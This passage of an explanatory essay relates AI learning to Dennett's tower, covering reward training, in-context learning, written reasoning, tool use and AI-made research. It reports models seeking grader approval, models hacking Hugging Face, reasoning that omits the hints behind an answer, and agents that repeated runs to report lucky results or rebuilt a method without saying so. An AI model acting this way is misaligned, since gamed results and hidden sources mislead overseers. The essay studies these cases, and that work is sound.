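Learning that the grader valued honesty changed the late version's behaviour. The documents didn't teach it to lie, since it broke its promise about as often before reading any. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of an open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

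These results come mainly from programming tasks and one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured the grader. Their definition also doesn't separate a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and found no effect. So reward training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, even if it did in o3.

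Meinke nevertheless thinks that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded this, so he attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. But the models might also have learned to get around whatever blocks a task, so an experiment that changes the model's beliefs is better evidence than an incident like this.

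A model can pursue reward in different ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that aims for a high reward over a whole training episode from one that aims for the reward that training credits to an individual action. It says the boundaries will probably be blurry in practice.

### Which traits spread

Variety in training may determine whether a general pursuit of reward displaces narrower habits. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, roughly following a power law.

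A simpler calculation, not taken from that post, shows why. Suppose each round of practice makes a strategy 10% more common relative to the alternatives, and training lasts 100 rounds. A trick that works on one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as a habit of asking what the grader wants. If there is only one kind of task, both get 100 rounds of practice and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If there are ten kinds, the trick gets only ten rounds and becomes 2.6 times as common as it was. The general habit gets all 100 and becomes nearly 14,000 times as common, which puts it ahead. (Under policy gradient, a rare strategy would get off to a much slower start than this.)

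In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general theory, *trait selection decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They ask which training pressures make some of a model's traits more common, and they check their mathematics against several reward-training set-ups. They hope measuring these pressures will give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

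The mathematics population biologists use to explain why some traits spread also applies to a round of reward training. The useful step appeared in both correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, so its variance in the Price equation is 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.234. The average reward was 2/3 for answers with the step and 0 for answers without it, so the slope of reward on the step is 0.667. The variance times the slope, 0.156, is the effect of selection. Adding the advantages of the three answers that contain the step and dividing by eight gives the same number.

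The match covers only the direct effect of a trait's own rewards. An unrewarded trait can still spread if it depends on the same weights as a rewarded one, much as a neutral gene can spread when it is close to a useful one on a chromosome. Counting traits before and after training also doesn't show which computations produced them.

*PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, uses the Price equation to split every training update into a part that reweights the variants a model already produces and a part that moves it towards new ones. A similar split for language models would help to settle how much of reward training is amplification of existing outputs.

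## Do in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning make a model a planner?

A trained model with fixed weights can still pick up a rule from a few examples in its input, and it can write pages of reasoning. Both happen before it answers, so they are the natural candidates for Dennett's Popperian layer. But a Popperian creature screens possible actions in addition to adapting quickly, so the model must have some possibilities to screen.

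### Fitting a line without changing the weights

If a model is given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" and continues with "6", it has in effect fitted a straight line, *y* = 2*x*, to two examples. This is *linear regression*, a convenient test case because statisticians know how different methods of fitting a line behave. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3, given pairs of numbers from linear and non-linear functions, sometimes predicted better than traditional statistical methods.

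Some part of the fixed network must do the fitting. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which keep a list of numbers for every piece of text in the input and update these lists layer by layer. *Attention heads* do much of this updating. A head compares the current piece with each earlier one and brings over information, mostly from the pieces that match best.

A simplified attention head can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Take the two examples above and a line *y* = *w* × *x*, with *w* starting at 0. If the loss is half the average squared error and the learning rate is 0.4, one step of gradient descent changes *w* by

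0.4 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = 2,

so the prediction for 3 is 3 × 2 = 6. An attention head can get there without calculating *w*. It multiplies the new input, 3, by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these products to weight the examples' outputs, 2 and 4, and scales the total:

(3 × 2 + 6 × 4) × 0.4 / 2 = 6.

Both calculations multiply the same numbers, only in a different order. (One step reaches the exact answer here because a learning rate of 0.4 happens to suit these examples.)

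Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small networks only on regression problems, with new ones at every step. A network with a single simplified layer matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained larger transformers on sets of 40 pairs. When the data contained no noise, these networks came closest to *least squares*, which calculates the best-fitting line directly. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a method that also accounts for how the slope of the loss changes. So even for straight lines, gradient descent may be only one of several methods a transformer can learn.

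### From regression problems to ordinary text

Those networks trained on the kind of problem they later solved, whereas a language model trains on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that showing some weights *could* carry out gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces them. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the hand-built version would need more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight tables to be zero, and the real tables have far fewer zeros.

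Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly. They put a few labelled examples, such as news stories sorted by topic, in LLaMA-7B's input, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples. The two methods favoured different next words. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69%, comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its input. The order of the examples also mattered much more when they were in the input than when they were used for fine-tuning. Order makes no difference to gradient descent when it averages over all the examples at once.

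This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't a small-scale version of fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model inside the network, because the researchers could test only two likely locations for such a model. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning.

### Recognising a familiar task

GPT-3, an early language model, favours "Polish" as the next word when given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the examples indicate which pattern from pretraining applies, rather than teaching the model a new rule. In this case, the pattern would come from biographies, which often give a nationality after a name.

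*Bayesian inference* updates the probability of each possibility according to how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose one kind of text gives a nationality after a name 90% of the time and another kind 30%, and the odds that a text is the first kind start at 1 to 9. Each example with a nationality triples those odds. They rise to 1 to 3, then 1 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so after four examples the first kind is 90% likely.

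Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, predictions made in this way become as accurate as possible given enough examples, even though lists of unrelated biographies are rare in ordinary text. Small networks that they trained on an artificial language also learned in context.

Ordinary language models can come close to a Bayesian method at predicting a function from examples. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from an unknown function. They compared the models with a Bayesian method that had the typical smoothness of such functions built in. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached those of the Bayesian method, and they were well below the errors from copying the nearest example.

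Predictions that resemble a Bayesian learner's don't prove that a language model is doing Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models violate the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner adds its own predictions to its data, its later forecasts should, on average, equal its current ones.

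### Circuits that match patterns

Other researchers look for the parts of the network that carry out in-context learning. The best known are *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", an induction head makes "C" more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this takes two heads. The first attaches to "C" the information that "B" came before it. When "B" comes up again, the second head finds the position with that information and copies "C" from it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying.

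Copying can't explain "Polish", which appears nowhere in the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which produce a compact code for the task itself. When researchers add this code to the network's calculation, the model does the task without any examples. In 12 language models, learning a task from ten examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing heads at random, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Induction heads do matter for what earlier studies had mostly measured, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th piece of a text than the 50th. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training.

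Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the examples' contributions to this code largely add up. The model also gives more weight to examples that make the task clear. If the task is to capitalise words, "NASA → NASA" fits both capitalising and copying, while "cat → CAT" fits only capitalising. When an input contains both kinds of example, attention shifts towards those like "cat → CAT".

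Recognising a known task and working out a new one can require different circuits. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated from a fixed collection of rules, each giving the probabilities of the next symbol based only on the current one. When there were few rules, a network learned to identify which one was in use and recall its probabilities. When there were many, it learned to count what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which also worked for rules absent from its training. With an intermediate number, it first learned the counting method and later switched to recalling memorised rules.

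The 2026 review *Context-Adaptive Inference* still lists Bayesian inference and induction heads among the leading hypotheses about in-context learning. They can both be true, since "Bayesian" describes the predictions a network makes, and induction heads are a circuit that could produce those predictions.

### Where are the candidates?

None of these mechanisms needs to generate and test anything. A network that takes a step of gradient descent doesn't try out rival lines, and an induction head copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. In-context learning therefore looks Humean, because the examples determine the result, much as the pairing of bell and food determined which connection changed in the dog's brain.

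Bayesian inference is the hardest case, because it uses the same arithmetic as selection. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times how well it predicted the evidence, divided by the average for all hypotheses. If "probability" becomes "share of the population" and predictive success becomes "rate of reproduction", the same formula describes natural selection among types that breed true. A network that stored rival tasks separately and strengthened the ones that fitted the examples could reasonably count as selective.

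But a network can get the same answer without storing rival hypotheses. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely before the first toss. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the Bayesian probability of another head is (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or two-thirds. The formula accounts for infinitely many possible biases, but using it requires only two counts. Even if a network did select among tasks, it would be selecting an interpretation of its examples rather than choosing an action by its consequences.

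In-context learning involves generate-and-test if the input contains the model's own attempts and their scores. The model writes several answers, a person or program scores them, and both answers and scores go back into the input for the next round. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention can weight earlier answers by their scores in much the same way as a simple policy-gradient method. In the paper's experiments, language models shifted towards the high-scoring answers. This is closer to Skinnerian learning than to planning, because the model has to produce an answer before it gets any feedback on it.

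### Learning how to learn from reward

Reward training can produce a network that learns from reward without changing its weights. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to choose between two levers, each of which gave a reward with its own probability. These probabilities stayed fixed within a round of 100 choices and changed between rounds. Ordinary reward training adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 rounds. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new pairs of levers.

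The frozen network still learned which lever was better. It learned by recording its choices and their results in its *activations*, the temporary numbers a network calculates as it runs. It beat two standard algorithms for this problem, though not the best possible one. When the researchers trained a network without giving it the reward from each choice, it did no better than chance.

The procedure a network learns in this way can differ from the one that trained it. The same researchers trained a network on Daw's two-step task, which has the same structure as the earlier example of the doors and the red and blue rooms. The training was model-free, but the network's choices looked model-based. The network may have looked ahead, or it could have learned a direct rule for responding to each combination of room and reward.

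Something similar may happen in the brain. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dopamine gradually adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until activity there carries out a second, faster form of reward learning. Both forms of learning would be Skinnerian.

Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning in time scale. Patel asked why companies still build training tasks for particular programs if models can learn so well in context. Amodei answered that the tasks are meant to give models enough variety to generalise, not to teach every skill separately. The lever experiments support this, because training on thousands of different problems taught the network a general way of choosing. But a process's time scale doesn't determine which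 of Dennett's layers it resembles, because planning can be slow and a quick learner may still have to try everything for real.

### Robots that test their moves

Alan Winfield and colleagues have built robots that clearly do test actions before performing them. In *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2021) call the part that does this a consequence engine. It contains a simulator with models of the robot and its surroundings, and an exact copy of the robot's control program. The engine typically generates 30 possible next actions, simulates each one 10 seconds into the future, evaluates the results and uses them to guide the robot's choice. It repeats this every half second, so it has to simulate 300 seconds in half a second, 600 times faster than real time.

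The method doesn't always work smoothly. In one experiment, two of these robots approached each other from opposite directions. They passed without trouble four times out of five. In the other cases, both turned toward the same side at the same moment and dodged back and forth before getting past.

The robots don't learn from any of this, because the engine clears its memory of the simulated outcomes after each cycle. Winfield and Blackmore therefore class them as Popperian but not Skinnerian. They also propose a version in which one robot describes a simulated move aloud and another runs the description in its own simulator. They would class that version as Gregorian but not Skinnerian. So the levels of Dennett's tower don't logically have to be nested, at least when engineers supply the parts.

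### What written reasoning can do

Winfield's robots use separate pieces of software for the generator, the simulator and the evaluator, whereas a language model writes everything with the same network. This makes it harder to tell whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer tests anything.

On the weak reading of "Popperian", which asks only that stored information screen actions beforehand, almost any language model qualifies. Training has already made most bad answers improbable, even if the model answers at once. The strong reading requires the model to work out what would happen if it took an action, and to choose on that basis. Suppose a traveller asks how to get to a meeting at ten o'clock. The model might do any of the following:

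- **Propose one answer.** "Take the 8.15 train."
- **Revise it.** "Take the 8.15 train. No, that doesn't run on Sundays, so take the 8.40."
- **Compare options by their predicted consequences.** "The train arrives at 9.20, which leaves time for a delay. The bus arrives at 9.55, so any traffic would make you late. Take the train."
- **Run code to see what happens.** The model writes a program that searches the timetable, and reads the result.

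Only the comparison is internal testing in the strong sense. In the revision, the model checks one proposal against a fact but doesn't work out what each alternative would lead to. The timetable search may be more reliable than the comparison, but its result comes from outside the model. If the program simulated the journey, it would do the same job as the simulator in Winfield's robots. The model and program together could then be Popperian in the strong sense, even if the model alone was not.

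Writing out intermediate steps also helps with calculations that don't involve choosing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to work out the next piece of text, but it can use a result it has already written as the starting point for another calculation. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) shows this for linear regression. Most earlier studies had found transformers whose predictions matched a single hidden step of gradient descent. In this one, the transformer learned to take many steps towards the correct line, writing down each estimate and starting the next step from it. Each estimate improves on the last, so the model is refining a single candidate, like Gabora's cook deciding on preserved lemon.

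### When does revising help?

Revising an answer improves it only if the model can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right. When it reviews its work, it spoils 5% of the correct answers and repairs 10% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy becomes

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78,

so the review does more harm than good. If it repaired 40% of the wrong answers instead, its accuracy would rise to 84%.

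In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. In July 2025 Ken Tsui reported that 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own answers, even though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures. The models could therefore fix the errors but didn't reliably start looking for them. Tsui suggested that this was because the human-written examples used in training rarely contain corrections, whereas reward training lets a model learn that corrections lead to higher rewards.

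### Does the text carry the calculation?

A model that writes out a comparison of two options may have chosen one before it wrote the comparison. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints at an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Even when the reasoning left out the hint, the rest of it may still have contributed to the answer.

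Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal computations of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same year. To add 36 and 59, the network used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, where the user had suggested an answer, the network worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. On an easier problem, it did carry out the calculation it wrote down.

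A model's written reasoning may matter more when the problem is harder. In July 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it. If a problem is too hard for the network to solve without writing, some of the calculation has to pass through the text, but people may still be unable to follow it. For example, the model might be comparing several options in the strange language seen in Koller's experiments without a reader being able to tell.

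Behaviour can provide evidence even when the text doesn't. Telling a model that the train has been cancelled is a poor substitute for a devaluation test, because the model may have read many texts in which people change their plans after a cancellation. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer. It suggests that later versions of o3 took a consequence into account, but it doesn't show whether they compared several options first.

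### Plans inside the network

A network can also plan without writing the plan down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it contained representations of possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The network was therefore preparing the end of the line before writing the beginning. It had more than one candidate, although these had to fit the rhyme and the sense. The experiment didn't show the network predicting what would happen if it used each word.

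Stronger evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. A wrong push can leave a box stuck for good, so thinking ahead helps. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by model-free reward training, with no simulator or planning program built in. They could read its planned pushes from its activations many moves ahead. Changing these plans changed its moves, and it solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before acting. This comes close to strong Popperian planning, but the network was small and not a language model.

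Planning also needs a model of the world that stays accurate when an action changes things, and good predictions don't guarantee one. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets until it predicted their positions very accurately. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied laws of force that made no physical sense and differed from one set of solar systems to another. An astronomer could use such a network to predict where a planet will be next year, but not where it would go if a passing star pulled it off course.

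## Are tool-using language models cultural learners?

Culture comes last in Dennett's tower. A child who can use her grandmother's rule about mushrooms already has reflexes, learns from reward and can plan a little. A language model trains first on the written products of a culture, and only later takes actions, receives rewards or uses tools. If pretraining stands in for evolution, as Karpathy suggests, then culture does for the model what natural selection does at the bottom of the tower.

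Researchers had tried the other order first. From about 2013, they used reward to train programs to play Atari games. These programs, like the web-page program that Karpathy worked on, had no pretraining on text. Karpathy told Patel that this focus on games was a "misstep".

The inverted order doesn't refute Dennett, because the lower floors of his tower still came first in the history of the culture. A model can skip them because people have already been through them. Somebody had to eat the white-gilled mushrooms, and somebody had to describe the result, before a model could read about it.

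### A reader or a library?

A Gregorian creature thinks with tools it gets from its culture. A dictionary contains more words than any person knows, but it isn't a Gregorian creature, because it does nothing with them. For the same reason, a model's weights stored on a disk aren't a Gregorian creature either.

A running model is another matter. To multiply 217 by 436 without a calculator, it can write down 1,302, 6,510 and 86,800 and add them to get 94,612. The written digits hold the intermediate results, as they do for a person with a pencil, and people invented the method. The model is therefore using an inherited tool to improve its own next step, which is most of what Dennett meant. (He also counted every Gregorian creature as a Popperian one, and that is harder to establish for language models.)

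The same model is a Gregorian tool for the person using it. Someone who asks it to explain a lease benefits from the work of lawyers and textbook writers without repeating any of it. So a language model, like a teacher, can be both a product of a culture and a way to access it.

### One script, two agents

"Tool use" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others:

- **Calling a tool.** The developer's instructions say to use the calculator for every sum, and the model writes the request in the right format.
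- **Choosing a tool.** The model has a calculator, a search engine and a way to run code, and picks the one that suits the problem.
- **Making a tool.** The model writes a program that didn't exist before.
- **Passing a tool on.** The model leaves the program where an agent that had no part in writing it can find it and see what it is for.

A language model can learn to call a tool by imitating examples, but to choose between tools, it needs some estimate of how much each would help. It can add to a culture only by making tools and passing them on.

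Suppose a company asks a software agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to combine the sales figures of forty suppliers. The agent writes a script and runs it on five sample files. The April total is wrong because one supplier writes 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. The second version looks up each supplier's date format but crashes on an empty file. The third gets all five samples right, so the agent saves it in a shared folder with a note on how to run it.

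A month later another agent gets the same job. It runs on the same weights and has no record of the earlier conversation, but it finds the note and uses the script. When the script fails on a new supplier's file, the agent adds the missing format and saves the improved version.

The script varies, and the trial on sample files selects among its versions. The second agent selects again when it uses the script instead of writing its own. The script and the note persist, but the model's weights do not change, so a copy of the model without access to the folder is no better at the job than before. A clerk, by contrast, would keep the skill after changing firms.

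The quality of the test determines what later agents inherit. If the five sample files had all come from one country, the first version would have passed, and every agent that trusted the note would have confused 3 April with 4 March. An agent that first tries the script on its own files, and rewrites the script if it fails, behaves like the "critical learners" in the models of culture.

*Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a group of coding agents improves the components in a shared repository, while the skills the agents use evolve alongside the code. In the example, habits such as checking for empty files would also compete for a place in the folder.

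### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to ask what kind of creature a language model is. These technologies all let people use information that others have gathered, after most of it has been thrown away. The price of copper, for example, compresses what thousands of miners and manufacturers know into one number, and a builder can respond to it without knowing why copper is scarce. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text into something that people can search, summarise and rearrange.

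On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot only seems like an agent, because people have always found it easier to take in information from a character, such as Hercules, Anansi or Peter Rabbit. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to think that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own.

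This is a good account of where a model's knowledge comes from and whose work produced it. The model could still be an agent, because the source of its knowledge doesn't determine what it can do with that knowledge. The agent in the example got its programming skills from other people's code, but it found the problem with the dates by running its script and looking at the total.

Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day discover things for itself, but they think current models are very far from this and that more computing power and data won't change that. People build new models of the world and revise them as they get new evidence, and without such innovation, they write, "there would be no point to imitation". Their argument therefore depends on whether language models only pass on what people already know.

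### The compass and the teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tried to test this. They distinguish passing on a belief faithfully, whether or not it is true, from correcting it through contact with the world. Children do both, copying even pointless steps in a demonstration but also experimenting. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in a typical language model's training is designed to correct beliefs in this way.

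In one of their problems, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The researchers gave such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They also asked which object went best with the usual tool, in which case the ruler was the right answer. The order of the options affected the models' answers, so the researchers put every question to each model in all six orders.

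| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the object that would work when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choice would score 33%. The model in the bottom row did far worse than that on the practical problems, presumably because the ruler's association with the compass kept attracting it. This fits the idea of an imitation engine very well. But GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children and 67 points ahead of text-davinci-003, an earlier model from the same company. With that much variation between models, the table was a weak basis for a conclusion about what language models in general can't do. (Picking a teapot from a list of three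 isn't quite invention either, for a child or a model.)

A preprint of the same work, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), describes a better test. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when a certain block, or sometimes a combination of blocks, is on it. The machine and its name are new to everyone, so nobody can have read how it works. Four-year-olds worked it out by playing freely with a virtual version. Language models that were given the children's observations in words struggled to do the same.

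The models in that experiment couldn't choose which blocks to try, but an agent with tools can run its own experiments. Yiu and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning systems, especially model-based ones, seek the truth in roughly the sense they mean, because they act on the world and learn from the result. Developers have since added a lot of reward training to language models. The 2023 argument was about systems that learned mostly from the statistics of text, and current models are no longer a clear example.

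### New mathematics

A problem in mathematics has since provided a harder test than teapots. Suppose an engineer has to connect a hundred towns by cable and knows what a cable between each pair would cost. The cheapest set of cables that connects them all is called a *minimum spanning tree*. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method that always finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. The best method they had found missed this target only by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below five for any network that could physically exist.

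On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method without the extra factor. They stated that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They checked the result, then simplified and clarified it.

No text could have contained this algorithm, because nobody knew it. A defender of the imitation view might still say that the model recombined familiar parts. The year's other results vary in how much they look like recombination. The day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, takes far more arithmetic to compute than its close relative, the determinant. Both proofs include a difficult new compression step, but both finish with *diagonalisation*, the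 construction of something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls this technique "the oldest trick in the book", and Georg Cantor was using it in the nineteenth century.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how well efficient methods can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that OpenAI's October proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers had been using. She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. So these systems can apparently make new mathematical tools as well as use old ones. A standard that excluded every recombination of known ideas would also exclude most human mathematics.

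In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) titled his post on it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke about a 2021 label for language models as mere repeaters of text. The claim that language models transmit but don't innovate is no longer tenable in mathematics. The narrower claim that learning from text alone isn't enough could still be true. The models he used also had reward training and could reason at length, so we can't infer from their success what pretraining alone would have achieved.

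The spanning-tree algorithm has also entered the culture. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, cited it before the end of November. That paper acknowledges help from two AI models with the writing.

### A training method that two models missed

Models have done less well at AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had published after the models' training data ended, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

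By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Accounting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier ones it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models hid this by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting good ones. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. The models were generating, testing and keeping what passed, but the differences they selected were due to chance, so later attempts could not build on them.

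Epoch then tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result. These results complicate a simple contrast between imitation and innovation, because the models had trouble even with imitation, and information about a method may not be enough to reproduce it.

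The difference from mathematics may be partly due to the test. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, can determine quickly and exactly whether a proof works. A training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly points out that most benchmarks measure progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. But Epoch tested one task, and its models were older than the one that found the spanning-tree algorithm, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the test.

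### AlphaEvolve

When a good automatic test exists, software can build the whole search around it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, is generate-and-test in the most literal sense. It evolves computer programs as follows:

1. People supply a simple starting program, some advice, and an *evaluator*, which runs any program and gives it a score.
2. The software picks some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a language model's input, along with their scores.
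3. The model reasons about them and proposes replacements for particular blocks of code in one of them.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. If it works and ranks highly enough, it goes into the database.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database deletes programs when it is full. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), besides considering scores, the database preserves variety in features such as program length, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. AlphaEvolve never changes the language model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with systems such as TTT-Discover, which keep training the model while it works on a problem.

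One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and the previous best, from 1969, needs 49. Finding the new method took 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. They usually asked for a program that spends, say, 100 seconds searching for a better answer than the best so far, rather than one that just writes down an answer, and they scored the program by what it found. One generate-and-test process therefore runs inside another. The inner process can test millions of candidates with little compute, while the language model, which is slow and needs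 much more compute, only has to improve the search method.

AlphaEvolve's variation isn't blind in the way mutation is. A random change to a program would usually be a spelling mistake, whereas the language model proposes changes that make sense given the code and scores it is shown. Campbell would have asked where this advantage came from, and it comes mostly from the human-written code in the model's training data. But too much guidance can hurt. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but more varied. On an easy problem, the most economical choice was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few dollars in total, but on a harder problem the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

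Final scores make such searches look more efficient than they are. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four similar systems. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was typically six steps long on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Nearly all the other attempts were dead ends. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had already deleted, perhaps because a model tends to return to familiar ideas.

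The most common change was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to its overall design were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score. Some gains were specific to the test. On one programming contest problem, two systems improved their public scores, but when the researchers rescored the programs on the contest's private tests, one system had gained 1,606 rating points and the other had lost 1,610.

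### Do populations of models accumulate improvements?

AlphaEvolve accumulates programs because its designers built a database to store them. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that language models had no culture of their own. The simplest form of culture he could imagine for them was a giant scratchpad that models would edit as they worked. He also asked why no model writes a book for other models to read.

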